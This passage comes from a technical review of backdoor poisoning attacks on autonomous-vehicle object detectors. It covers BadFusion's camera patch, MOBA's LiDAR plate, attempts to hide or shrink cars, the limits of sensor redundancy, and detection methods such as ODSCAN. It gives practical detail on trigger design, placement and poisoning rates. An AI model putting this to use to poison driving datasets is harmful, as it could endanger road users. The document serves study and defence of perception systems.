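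False labels worked better in both LiDAR comparisons. In the roof attack, the fake-car version hid 75% of cars, while deleting boxes hid 92% at the same poisoning rate. For PointBA's classifiers, using correct labels cut the ASR from more than 95% to about half. Overall, keeping labels correct reduces an attack's success rate by between zero and about 45 points, with the smallest reductions where the attacker can use the unlabelled background.

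The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on the detector. To hide objects from Faster R-CNN on COCO, Chan and colleagues needed false labels in 20% of the images to reach an ASR of 80.0%, while Cheng and colleagues kept the labels correct but altered every image and reached 77.0%. On YOLOv3, the attack with correct labels did better with less poison, reaching 93.5% at a 10% rate, compared with 57.4% at a 20% rate for false labels. The tests count different objects, so only large differences between them are informative. Optimising the trigger can greatly reduce the amount of poison needed, at least for image classifiers, where *Narcissus* reports success after poisoning 0.05% of the training set. *Mirage* lacks the control needed to show whether this carries over to LiDAR.

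Keeping the labels correct mainly limits which goals an attacker can pursue. Correctly labelled examples can teach a detector to associate a trigger with "background" or "car", which is enough to hide an object or make the detector report one that isn't there. Making it mistake a pedestrian for a car requires more, because it must also stop reporting the pedestrian, and no correctly labelled example teaches it to do that. In the LiDAR test, the large number of inserted points seems to have stopped the detector from reporting the pedestrian.

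A resizing attack is harder still, since every box in the training data has the right size. An attacker could perhaps put the trigger only on unusually short cars, so that the detector learns to predict a short box wherever the trigger appears, but none of the studies discussed here tried this.

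## A camera sticker against a camera-LiDAR detector

A flat sticker hardly changes a point cloud, so attacks on LiDAR detectors use objects such as a ball, a cargo bag or a plate instead. A detector with feature-level fusion also takes in camera images, where a sticker is clearly visible. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a detector through the camera alone. The attacker edits some training images and their bounding boxes but leaves the point clouds unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model or control its training.

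The main version is a resizing attack. The attacker puts a small patch on a car in the image and shrinks the car's 3D box by 75%. The car's LiDAR points are the same with or without the patch, so the detector can only learn when to predict the small box by using the image. The patch's signal must therefore remain detectable after the model merges the data from the two sensors.

### How fusion loses most of a patch

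MVX-Net, an early fusion detector, shows how this step works (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019). One network turns the camera image into a map of features. The software then projects each LiDAR point onto the image and attaches the features at that position to the point. The rest of the detector works only with the points, so it never receives features from parts of the image where no point landed.

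Suppose the camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and the LiDAR's pulses are again 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. On a car 20 metres ahead, neighbouring pulses in a row land 7 centimetres apart, which is 2.4 pixels in the image, and the rows are 4.9 pixels apart. About one pixel in twelve receives a point. This share is the same at any distance, because the gaps between pulses grow in proportion to distance while the image scale shrinks in the same proportion.

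The grid below shows a patch of black (B) and white (W) pixels in two frames. LiDAR points land where every second column meets every fourth row, and dots mark the pixels that no point hits. Between the frames, the car moves one pixel relative to the pulses.

```
Patch in image     Left after fusion,   Left after fusion,
                   frame 1              frame 2
B W B W B W        B . B . B .          . W . W . W
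W B W B W B        . . . . . .          . . . . . .
B W B W B W        . . . . . .          . . . . . .
W B W B W B        . . . . . .          . . . . . .
B W B W B W        B . B . B .          . W . W . W
W B W B W B        . . . . . .          . . . . . .
```

Only 6 of the 36 pixels remain in each frame, a problem that Chaturvedi and colleagues call trigger sparsity. The remaining pixels are all black in the first frame and all white in the second, which they call trigger inconsistency. A detector trained on many such frames never receives the chessboard pattern and has nothing stable to link to the small box.

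In the experiments, the patch covered 225 pixels (15 by 15). Usually 25 to 35 of these received a LiDAR point, but the number ranged from 0 to 60.

### A plain colour in the right place

BadFusion uses a single-colour patch to address inconsistency. If every pixel in the grid were green, both frames would deliver six green pixels. To reduce sparsity, the attacker slides a window over the car and puts the patch where the window contains the most projected points. The ratio of pulses to pixels is the same at every distance, so the density of points on a car probably varies mainly with how many pulses come back. The best place for the patch is therefore likely to be bodywork rather than glass, whereas MOBA uses the rear window.

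The attacker has LiDAR data for the training frames but usually not for the scene of the attack. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore trained a separate Faster R-CNN to predict from the image alone where a car's LiDAR points are densest. Using these predictions instead of real LiDAR data lowered the ASR by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

The choice of cars to poison also matters. In the main tests, the number of surviving pixels per poisoned car followed a bell curve. When the distribution was skewed, the ASR on MVX-Net fell from 95.3% to 87.0% with one selection of cars and 60.6% with another. The second selection also badly degraded the detector on clean data, reducing its mAP to 40.2.

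### Results on three detectors

Chaturvedi and colleagues used KITTI's training frames and a poisoning rate of 15%, as MOBA later did. The rate probably refers to cars rather than frames, because they report that raising it by 5 percentage points added 800 poisoned samples, whereas 5% of the frames is 186. They tested on cars that KITTI rates as easy, which are large in the image and fully visible.

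For comparison, they adapted three older camera attacks to the same goal, patch size and poisoning rate: BadDet, the attack by Luo and colleagues, and an attack from image classification that optimises the patch's pattern. The table gives mAP on clean data and the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | MVX-Net, clean mAP | MVX-Net, ASR | Focals Conv-F, clean mAP | Focals Conv-F, ASR | EPNet, clean mAP | EPNet, ASR |
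|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | – | 94.8 | – | 94.4 | – |
| Optimised pattern | 18.9 | 49.5 | 94.7 | 5.5 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| BadDet | 36.1 | 39.3 | 96.4 | 6.9 | 94.5 | 5.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 65.0 | 46.7 | 93.8 | 7.9 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| BadFusion, predicted position | 88.7 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 92.4 |
| BadFusion, position from LiDAR | 88.7 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 94.3 |

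The paper's text gives 94.3% as BadFusion's result on EPNet, but that is the version with LiDAR data. Without it, the ASR is 92.4%.

The clearest evidence for BadFusion comes from Focals Conv-F, where it succeeded in nine out of ten cases without lowering clean mAP, while the older attacks had almost no effect. The older attacks also serve as a rough control. Cars with their patches kept normal boxes, so covering part of a car with a small patch is not enough to shrink its box.

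On EPNet, by contrast, two of the three older attacks worked about as well as BadFusion, and the optimised pattern did slightly better, so an attacker would have had little need for BadFusion.

### Why EPNet is easier to attack

The likely reason is that EPNet samples the image more densely. *EPNet* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) restores the feature map to full image size. A projected point usually falls between pixels, so EPNet blends the features of the four nearest ones. Thirty points on the patch can then sample up to 120 of its 225 pixels instead of 30. EPNet also attaches image features at four coarser scales, where each feature summarises a wider area, so a point that lands beside the patch can still pick up some of the patch's signal.

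Focals Conv-F, described in *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), uses less of the image. It uses only a few image layers, at a quarter of the original resolution, and adds their features to its output only at positions it predicts are important.

Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute EPNet's weakness to its blending of neighbouring features, but its full-size map and use of several scales seem more important. Blending alone probably doesn't explain the weakness, because a widely used implementation of MVX-Net's fusion step also blends neighbouring features by default (OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.models.fusion_layers.point_fusion*). Chaturvedi and colleagues prepared their data with OpenMMLab's software, but don't state whether their MVX-Net used this fusion code.

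For the other two detectors, too, pixels lost to sparse sampling can hardly be the whole reason the older attacks failed. MVX-Net takes its features from a deep layer of an image network, where each feature summarises many pixels. Focals Conv-F uses a feature map at quarter resolution, where a 15-pixel patch covers only about 14 positions, and 25 to 35 points should hit most of them.

A plain colour can't fully explain BadFusion's success either, because Luo and colleagues' patch is also plain white by default. If Chaturvedi and colleagues kept that default, the gap on Focals Conv-F between 7.9% and 90.5% must come largely from the patch's position or the selection of cars. They did not test a plain patch in a random position, which would have separated these effects. When they used a mostly plain patch with a few pixels of other colours, like an emoji or a decal, the ASR on MVX-Net fell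 from 95.3% to 79.5%.

The patch's position may also explain why BadDet failed on EPNet while the other two older attacks succeeded. BadDet usually puts the patch in a corner of the car's bounding box. That corner often shows road or background, so LiDAR points that land there don't belong to the car.

EPNet is designed to reduce the influence of misleading image features, such as those caused by glare or an obstruction. For each point, it computes a weight between 0 and 1 from the features of both sensors and multiplies the image features by it. EPNet learns to compute this weight from the training data, so poisoned data can teach it to give the trigger a high weight.

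Newer designs often sample the image even more densely. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *BEVFusion* that fewer than 5% of camera features match a LiDAR point when the sensor has 32 laser beams. BEVFusion keeps all the camera features by spreading each one along its line of sight over 118 possible distances, weighted by likelihood. It then sums the results on a top-down map of the scene, where it merges them with the LiDAR features. Every part of a patch contributes to that map, so older camera attacks may work unchanged on such a detector, though Chaturvedi and colleagues didn't test one.

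*Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a roadside detector that also builds a full map from camera features and uses those features to compute a mask over the LiDAR features. In principle, a camera trigger could then suppress LiDAR evidence as well as add false camera evidence.

### Weak points in the MVX-Net results

BadFusion's lead over the older attacks on MVX-Net (95.3% ASR against 39 to 49%) is much weaker evidence than its lead on Focals Conv-F, because the older attacks lowered clean mAP from 93.8 to between 18.9 and 65.0. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that these detectors predicted small boxes whether or not the patch was there. Their ASR therefore doesn't measure a backdoor, and a developer would reject such detectors immediately.

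It is unclear why this happened. If a detector can't recognise the trigger, the shrunken boxes look like random errors in 15% of the training examples. For large errors, the box-size loss grows in proportion to the error, not its square, so training should favour the size that most examples show. Focals Conv-F did keep predicting full-size boxes. The collapse on MVX-Net resembles BadFusion's own result with the worse of the two lopsided selections of cars. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't say whether they selected cars as carefully for the older attacks, so part of the gap may come from the selection.

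The effect of patch size is also puzzling. Training with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels instead of 15 by 15 lowered the ASR from 95.3% to 62.4%. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the larger patch reached 84.0% and the smaller one 91.5%. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the larger patch's lower ASR to greater variation in the number of surviving pixels, which usually ranges from 38 to 55 for the larger patch and from 25 to 35 for the smaller one. But the relative variation is almost the same, since the upper end of each range is about 1.4 times the lower end.

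Another of their tests is evidence against this explanation. They trained a detector with the 15-pixel patch and tested it with other sizes. The ASR was 90.1% with a 10-by-10-pixel patch and 97.7% with a 50-by-40-pixel patch, which covers nearly nine times the area of the training patch. A backdoor that works across these sizes should not depend much on the exact number of surviving pixels. The drop to 62.4% may be partly due to chance differences between training runs, but Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

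As in MOBA, the ASR is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify how much a box must shrink to count as a success. With BadFusion's patch, Focals Conv-F still had an mAP of 28.0 on cars. Average precision can't be much higher than the share of cars a detector finds, so about 28% or more of the cars must still have had an acceptable box. But according to the ASR, the attack failed on only 9.5% of the cars. If both figures refer to the same cars, the attack was counted as a success on nearly a fifth of them even though their boxes still matched the true ones. At KITTI's usual threshold, such boxes can have lost only about a tenth of each dimension, which would seldom matter to a planner.

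### No test with a real sticker

Chaturvedi and colleagues pasted every patch into KITTI's recorded images rather than filming a car with a sticker on it. In later work on MOBA, the group reran BadFusion on recordings of a real car but added a LiDAR trigger, so that test doesn't show what a sticker can do alone.

The digital tests should be easier than a real attack for two reasons. First, the software chose the best patch position separately for each image. A real sticker stays where the attacker put it, but the densest area may change as the other vehicle approaches from a different angle.

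Second, a real sticker looks smaller from farther away. With the camera and LiDAR assumed above, a sticker 30 centimetres wide would appear as follows.

| Distance | Width in the image | LiDAR points on the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 21 pixels | 37 |
| 20 m | 10.5 pixels | 9 |
| 30 m | 7 pixels | 4 |

At 20 metres, the sticker looks about as large to the camera as the smallest patch tested, which still worked 90% of the time, so an attack at that distance is plausible if lighting and viewing angle don't interfere. There is no evidence for smaller patches, so a sticker meant to work from 30 metres would need to be about 43 centimetres wide to match the smallest tested size.

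A plain trigger has the practical advantage of containing no fine detail for image processing to destroy. The ASR was 94.9% with noise added to the images and 95.0% with the images compressed to 60% of their original quality. But a car's bodywork is also a large area of plain colour, so a car painted in the trigger's colour might set off the backdoor by accident, and the sticker might not stand out on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report results by car colour. They mention that a patch placed where two cars overlap in the image can also shrink or remove the wrong car's box.

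### Moving a box instead of deleting it

For the disappearance attack, Chaturvedi and colleagues move the car's annotated box by doubling or halving its distance ahead and to the side. A car 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right gets a box either 40 metres ahead and 6 to the right, or 10 metres ahead and 1.5 to the right. They argue that deleting the box wouldn't work as well because a deleted box doesn't contribute to the training loss. On MVX-Net, the ASR was 89.9% with the boxes moved farther away and 94.7% with them moved closer.

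Deleting boxes can train a detector to miss objects, because detectors train on unlabelled areas as background, so the argument against deletion is wrong as a general claim. How well deletion works depends on the detector. It hid most cars in the roof attack. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, it hid nearly all objects from DINO but fewer than half from FCOS and Faster R-CNN. Chaturvedi and colleagues later deleted boxes themselves in MOBA, with some success on MVX-Net.

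Moving a box leaves the car's true position unlabelled, just as deleting the box does. If unlabelled areas had no effect on training, moving the box would not train the detector to stop reporting the car at its true position. Moving the box may still work better on MVX-Net, but Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report a test of deletion with the camera patch, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

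The disappearance success rates are also doubtful. With a 10-pixel patch and boxes moved closer, the paper reports that 96.0% of boxes vanished, but also an mAP of 44.5 on the same kind of data. A detector that misses 96% of cars can't score that high, so either the two figures refer to different cars or the ASR counts something other than missed cars.

They also don't report how often the detector placed a car at the false position, which is what the moved boxes train it to do. This affects safety because the vehicle may brake sooner than it needs to if the detector places a car 20 metres ahead at 10 metres, but may not brake in time if the detector places it at 40 metres or detects nothing.

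## Whether a second sensor raises the attacker's cost

BadFusion needs a trigger in only one of the detector's two sensors, although engineers usually expect a second sensor to prevent this kind of failure. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reasoning: no single sensor is reliable enough in every situation, so a vehicle combines several that complement each other.

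- The sensors fail independently, so an attack on one leaves the other working.
- The attacker therefore has to trigger both.
- If the attacker triggers only one, the model detects the disagreement and discounts the wrong sensor.

These premises can hold in late fusion, depending on how the vehicle reconciles its two lists of objects. In feature-level fusion, whether they hold depends on what the network learned from its training data, which the attacker has altered.

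### One label for two sensors

In feature-level fusion, each image and its point cloud share one set of annotations, so a false box becomes the training target for the pair even if only the image or only the point cloud contains the trigger. The network can use only the input with the trigger to predict when the false box applies, so it learns to associate the failure with that sensor's data.

As a simplified example, suppose a network predicts a car's length in metres by adding a contribution from each sensor:

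$$\text{length} = \underbrace{2.2}_{\text{camera}} + \underbrace{2.2 + w\,t}_{\text{LiDAR}}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the point cloud contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and training sets the weight $w$. Clean cars are 4.4 metres long. If the attacker labels cars with the trigger as 1.1 metres long, training moves $w$ towards −3.3. The camera still contributes 2.2 metres, but nothing in the sum limits how much the LiDAR branch can subtract.

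Two separate detectors would report lengths of 4.4 and 1.1 metres for this car, and later software could compare them. The fusion network outputs only the 1.1-metre length. It could in principle learn to give less weight to a sensor that contradicts the other, but the poisoned examples train it to do the opposite. Their labels make the training loss lower when the network follows the trigger in the point cloud, even though the image shows a full-sized car.

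When the trigger is a real object, the camera and LiDAR may agree about the scene. The image shows a car with a small sign, and the point cloud contains a car with a small plate. Both inputs are accurate and the error is in the network's learned response, so a check that only compares the inputs would not detect the attack.

### A LiDAR trigger with clean training images

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested such an attack in MOBA, whose trigger is a painted plate on a car's rear window. They added simulated plates to the training point clouds, left the matching camera images unchanged, and trained MVX-Net on the pairs. On recordings of a car with a real plate, the resizing attack had an attack success rate of 95.9%.

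The same attack succeeded 93.9% of the time on VoxelNet, the LiDAR-only detector that MVX-Net extends with camera features, so adding the camera gave no measurable protection. If both tests had 49 samples, which seems likely from the percentages, the attack succeeded 47 times with the camera and 46 times without it.

The plate appeared in the final test images because it was a physical object in front of the camera. But the poisoned training images had not contained it, so the network could not have learned a link between the sign's appearance and the small box.

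As with the LiDAR-only detectors, no unpoisoned MVX-Net was tested on these recordings, so we can't tell how much of the 95.9% comes from the backdoor. This matters less for redundancy, because even if the plate also disturbs a clean detector, adding the camera did not correct that disturbance.

The disappearance attack's lower ASR on MVX-Net (58.3%) could mean the camera helps the detector keep finding the car, but the corresponding VoxelNet figure is too doubtful for a comparison.

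The MOBA paper also reports an ASR of 63.3% for BadFusion on MVX-Net, well below the 95.3% in the original study. The researchers changed the attack, so this is not a failed replication. They replaced BadFusion's plain patch with the "Baby on Board" design, added a simulated plate to the point clouds and tested the trigger on the rear window, which returns few LiDAR points.

The 63.3% therefore comes from a different attack, which puts triggers in both sensors. BadFusion's original digital result and MOBA's result suggest that a trigger in either sensor alone can shrink a car's bounding box on MVX-Net.

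### Two detectors and a rule

The redundancy argument is strongest for late fusion, because each detector learns separately and neither can overwrite the other's output. None of the backdoor studies discussed here attacked such a system, so the following numbers are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose a vehicle has a camera detector and a LiDAR detector that fail independently. Each fails 90% of the time when its trigger is present. Without its trigger, each misses 5% of objects and reports a false object at a given spot 1% of the time. The vehicle can accept any object that either detector reports, or only objects that both report.

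| Outcome | Either may report | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real object missed, no trigger | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Real object missed, one sensor triggered | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| Real object missed, both triggered | 81% | 99% |
| False object accepted, one sensor triggered | 90% | 0.9% |
| False object accepted, both triggered | 99% | 81% |

With two detectors and a fixed rule for combining their outputs, the designer can make it harder to hide a car or to create a phantom object, but not both. If either detector may report an object, an attacker who wants to hide a car has to defeat both. A trigger for one sensor succeeds only when the other detector happens to miss the car (0.9 × 0.05). But a single trigger is enough to create a phantom. If both detectors must agree, creating a phantom requires two triggers, but hiding a car requires only one.

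If the vehicle has a third independent detector and accepts whatever at least two of the three report, a trigger for one sensor hides an object 8.8% of the time and creates a phantom object 1.8% of the time. An attacker then has to trigger two sensors for either goal, and triggering two hides an object 82% of the time.

Resizing attacks need a separate rule because both detectors still detect the car, and their outputs differ only in its size. Keeping the larger box would defeat a trigger that shrinks boxes but not one that enlarges them.

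Assuming that the two detectors miss objects independently is also optimistic, because detectors tend to miss the same ones, such as distant or partly hidden pedestrians. If the camera detector misses 30% of pedestrians at a certain range, a LiDAR trigger alone hides 27% of the pedestrians at that range instead of 4.5%.

One trigger can also make both detectors fail at once. A cargo bag on a roof changes both the image and the point cloud, so an attacker who has poisoned both datasets needs only one object. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, cites a 2021 study that pursued the same idea with adversarial examples, using physical attacks to make an object invisible to both camera and LiDAR. The two detectors may also share labels. If a developer derives the camera boxes from the 3D annotations, deleting one 3D box poisons both training sets.

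The vehicle also can't treat every disagreement between the detectors as an attack. With the miss rates assumed above, the two detectors disagree on 9.5% of real objects when no trigger is present, or about two objects per frame in a scene with 20. A useful alarm would have to look for disagreements that persist, but a pedestrian who is hard for the camera detector to find would produce one, as would a trigger that works in every frame.

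### What single-sensor attacks show

Studies of fusion models trained on unpoisoned data provide indirect evidence. They don't measure how well a backdoor works, but they do show whether a fusion model falls back on its intact sensor when the other one supplies bad data.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked a segmentation network that combines colour and thermal images of city streets. They used the network's weights to calculate small changes to the pixels. With the largest changes, altering both images did only slightly more damage than altering one. The network kept 27% of its clean mIoU when they altered both, 29% when they altered only the colour image and 33% when they altered only the thermal image.

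Attacking both images did help when the changes were smallest. The network kept 53% of its clean mIoU after an attack on the colour image, 55% after one on the thermal image, and 35% after an attack on both. By analogy, a backdoor attacker with a weak trigger might gain from using both sensors, while one with a strong trigger would have little reason to.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave a KITTI detector three inputs: the camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map from a pair of cameras. They altered one input at a time, again with full knowledge of the model. The table gives the average precision for cars.

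| Fusion method | No attack | Image altered | LiDAR depth altered | Stereo depth altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features joined together | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Features averaged | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Trained to exclude a bad input | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

With ordinary fusion, two intact inputs could not outweigh one bad one. Averaging combines internal features rather than taking a majority vote, so one input with extreme values can dominate the result.

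The detector in the last row has an additional network that compares the features of all three inputs. It outputs a probability $o_i$ that input $i$ is the inconsistent one, and a probability $o_4$ that none is. The fusion layer then calculates

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\,e_i$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ each combine two inputs and leave out the remaining one, and $e_4$ combines all three. If the network is certain that someone has altered the LiDAR depth map, it uses only the version without that map. On KITTI, it identified the altered input in 94 to 98% of cases.

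A fusion model can therefore learn to detect disagreement, but the developer must train it to do so. The result may not carry over to backdoors, because the additional network learned from calculated pixel changes that make one input inconsistent with the others, whereas a plate or a cargo bag is a real object that every sensor can record correctly. Yang and colleagues also had a third input, and with only two, a mismatch alone does not show which sensor is wrong.

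### The dominant sensor

Fusion models often depend much more on one sensor than on the other. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested two versions of BEVFusion, which merges camera and LiDAR features on a top-down map, with one type of sensor switched off at a time. Without the cameras, mAP on nuScenes fell from 66.9 to 56.2 for one version and from 68.1 to 57.3 for the other. With the cameras working but no LiDAR, it fell to 0.0 for both.

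Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, found a similar imbalance. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 69.2 to 62.6 when they removed all six camera views, and to 12.1 when they removed most of the LiDAR's beams. They attribute such failures to corrupted features that leak into the shared map and distort the input to the rest of the detector. Their result for partial LiDAR failure differs from that of Zhang, Wang and Zuo, who still measured an mAP of 41.2 with four beams left.

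Camera-radar fusion models depend more on the camera than on the radar. Zhou and colleagues tested two object detectors, CRN and RADIANT. Heavy motion blur in the images lowered the mAP of both by 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by about 3%. The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the relative drops are comparable.

Zhou and colleagues explain that camera-radar detectors usually find candidate objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match one. This filter could stop a radar trigger on an empty road from creating a phantom object, but it would probably not stop a trigger on a real car, because the radar points would match the car found in the image.

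An attacker can put the trigger in the sensor a model relies on less, because poisoned labels can teach the model to use information it would otherwise mostly ignore, though a trigger in the dominant sensor seems likely to be more effective. BadFusion's camera patch, for example, worked on Focals Conv-F, a detector built around LiDAR. A developer who inspects only the LiDAR data, because the model relies on it most, could miss such an attack.

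Developers can reduce the imbalance with modality dropout, which removes one sensor's data at random during training. Dropout alone raised one BEVFusion version's mAP from 0.0 to 12.1 without LiDAR, but lowered its mAP from 66.9 to 56.1 with both sensors. Zhang and colleagues first trained a camera-only path and then trained the detector to combine it with the LiDAR, which gave an mAP of 32.8 without LiDAR and 68.3 with both sensors.

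Nobody appears to have tested whether modality dropout weakens a backdoor. In the version that Zhang, Wang and Zuo used, a training example keeps both sensors half the time, loses the camera a quarter of the time, and loses the LiDAR a quarter of the time. A poisoned example with a LiDAR trigger would therefore keep the trigger three-quarters of the time. Dropout could even make the backdoor stronger, because in a third of those cases the model would have no camera image to use instead of the trigger.

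A working camera-only path would at least let the vehicle compare camera-only results with fused ones. The camera-only detector in this study had an mAP of 32.6, less than half that of the fused detector, so the two would often disagree even without an attack.

### What the attacker has to pay for

"Cost" covers several things that an attacker needs, and fusion affects them differently.

| What the attacker needs | Feature-level fusion | Late fusion |
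|---|---|---|
| Access to labels | The same as for one sensor | More, if the detectors have separate training sets |
| Sensors to trigger | One | One or two, depending on the goal and the rule |
| Poisoned data | Perhaps slightly more | No test |
| A suitable trigger | Harder to make for the camera on some detectors | Harder to make if one object has to work on both sensors |
| Knowledge of the fusion method | Little | The rule, to choose a goal that one trigger can achieve |

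In feature-level fusion, a second sensor does not change the label access an attacker needs, because the sensors share the same annotations. An attacker who can delete or shrink a box in a LiDAR dataset can do the same in a dataset that pairs LiDAR with another sensor. It is unclear whether an attack on a fusion model could work without false labels, since *Mirage* tested its clean-label attack only on detectors that use LiDAR alone.

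The only direct comparison of poisoning rates comes from MOBA. The table gives the ASR of the resizing attack in per cent.

| Poisoning rate | VoxelNet, LiDAR only | MVX-Net, LiDAR and camera |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 69.0 |
| 15% | 93.9 | 95.9 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 21 points lower on the fusion model. This is the best evidence that adding a camera makes a LiDAR backdoor harder to plant, but it is weak. Each figure seems to come from one training run, and MVX-Net's ASR hardly rises between 5% and 10% before jumping by 27 points, which suggests that results vary widely by chance between runs. Even if the gap is real, the attacker can close it by poisoning 15% of the frames instead of 10%, which is 186 more frames in KITTI's training set. Someone who republishes a whole dataset can easily add them, though a car owner who contributes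 recordings might find it harder.

Fusion has a clearer effect on how a camera trigger is made. Ordinary patches rarely worked on Focals Conv-F, so the attacker had to design one that still works after the fusion step, though later attackers can copy a published design. On EPNet, two of the three ordinary patches worked about as well as BadFusion's. The protection therefore depends on how the detector samples the image, and a second sensor alone does not guarantee it. MOBA's plate needed no changes for the fusion model.

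The attacker doesn't need to know much about how the sensors are combined either. Chaturvedi and colleagues designed BadFusion's patch around the sparse image sampling common to many fusion models. In adversarial research, Yang and colleagues report that changes calculated on a model with a single input also fooled the fusion model, even though the attacker knew neither the fusion method nor the other inputs.

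### Radar, shared maps and shared features

The direct evidence covers only three camera-LiDAR detectors: MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F and EPNet. No published backdoor study appears to cover BEVFusion-type detectors or camera-radar fusion. The sensor-failure results make a LiDAR trigger an obvious candidate for attacking BEVFusion, but a model may respond differently to a trigger it was trained on than to missing data.

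The second sensor can also belong to another vehicle. In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data to cover each other's blind spots. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) says they most often exchange internal features, which need less bandwidth than raw data. Some systems combine features from vehicles with different sensors or models. The study's attack manipulates what the vehicles share while they drive, so it is not a backdoor. If vehicles exchange finished bounding boxes instead of features, the study calls it trivial for a malicious participant to add or change one.

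*Mirage* describes BadMDA, a clean-label attack that appears to be the only backdoor attack aimed at vehicles that share features. No results for it seem to be openly available, so its success rate and the number of vehicles the attacker would have to control are unclear. If the receiving network learns from shared labels, as a camera-LiDAR network does, a trigger recorded by one vehicle might be enough to hide an object from the others.

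## Finding and removing backdoors in detectors

A second sensor often fails to correct a backdoored model, so developers also need ways to find the backdoor. Some defences examine a trained model before deployment, and others check or clean each image while the detector runs.

### One answer or many boxes

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, which give one answer per image. STRIP, for example, blends a suspicious image with a series of clean ones and classifies each blend. With an ordinary image, the answer changes from blend to blend. With a triggered image, it tends to stay at the attacker's label. STRIP measures the difference with entropy,

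$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$. If it gives 98% to one class and 2% to another, $H$ is 0.10. If it splits evenly between them, $H$ is 0.69. An unusually low average over the blends suggests a trigger.

A detector returns many boxes, each with its own class probabilities, so Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP by averaging the entropy of all the boxes in an image. They tested this version on Faster R-CNN against BadDet's four attacks, with a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images. It missed at least 30% of the poisoned images for every attack.

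Averaging probably explains part of this failure. Suppose the entropy of clean boxes has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, as Chan and colleagues estimated for a later defence, and a trigger lowers one box to 0.05. That box is 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, but in an image with ten boxes, the average falls only from 0.55 to 0.50. If the boxes' entropies vary independently, that drop is about one standard deviation of the ten-box average, and many clean images would score that low. Disappearance attacks are even harder to detect this way because a missing box has no entropy to measure.

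Other classifier defences did no better. One classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored from its response to single-pixel changes, and it was right for 17 of 30 models, when guessing would get about 15. Chan and colleagues also rule out pruning, because the defender would need to know the attacker's goal and have images containing the trigger to measure pruning's effect.

### Reconstructing the trigger

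A defender who has the model's weights can search for a trigger. They start with an arbitrary patch, calculate how each of its pixels affects the model's output on clean images, and adjust the patch until it causes a failure. If a small patch causes the failure on most images, the model probably has a backdoor.

To scan a classifier, the defender mainly has to repeat the search for each possible target class. In a detector, the patch could be anywhere and could affect any box, and a 300 by 300 pixel image has about two billion possible boxes. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model. TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, allowed ten minutes per model.

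ODSCAN narrows the search in three steps.

1. It pastes random patches on or near objects and records which other classes gain the highest scores. It keeps the five most promising pairs of victim and target class. Background counts as a class, so "person to background" covers a disappearance attack and "background to person" an appearance attack.
2. For each pair, it optimises a patch placed near the victim objects. It works on the candidate boxes before NMS, because the yes-or-no decisions in NMS leave the search no slope to follow. At first it tries to change all the relevant boxes, then concentrates on those that respond most.
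3. It tests the finished patch on clean images and considers both the success rate and the confidence of the resulting boxes. The success rate alone is not enough. Some patches fool an honest model more than half the time, while a reconstructed trigger often reaches only 50 to 70%.

The defender needs the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. A scan takes about 431 seconds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test on 594 models, 290 of them backdoored, from two rounds of the competition. Cheng and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 94% across all attacks, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from classification.

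ODSCAN came first in the harder of the two rounds with an AUROC of 0.926, and the runner-up scored 0.763. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

ODSCAN is fast because it assumes that the trigger is a patch close to the victim object and that the attack turns one particular class into another, but these assumptions also limit it. Neither holds for whole-scene attacks such as SPONGE, which fills the image with false boxes, and BLINDING, which removes all detections.

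### Counting the boxes before NMS

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistScan, which detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. It relies on the observation that poisoned training changes which classes a detector favours, even on clean images. A misclassification attack makes its target class more common among the candidate boxes, and a disappearance attack makes its target class rarer.

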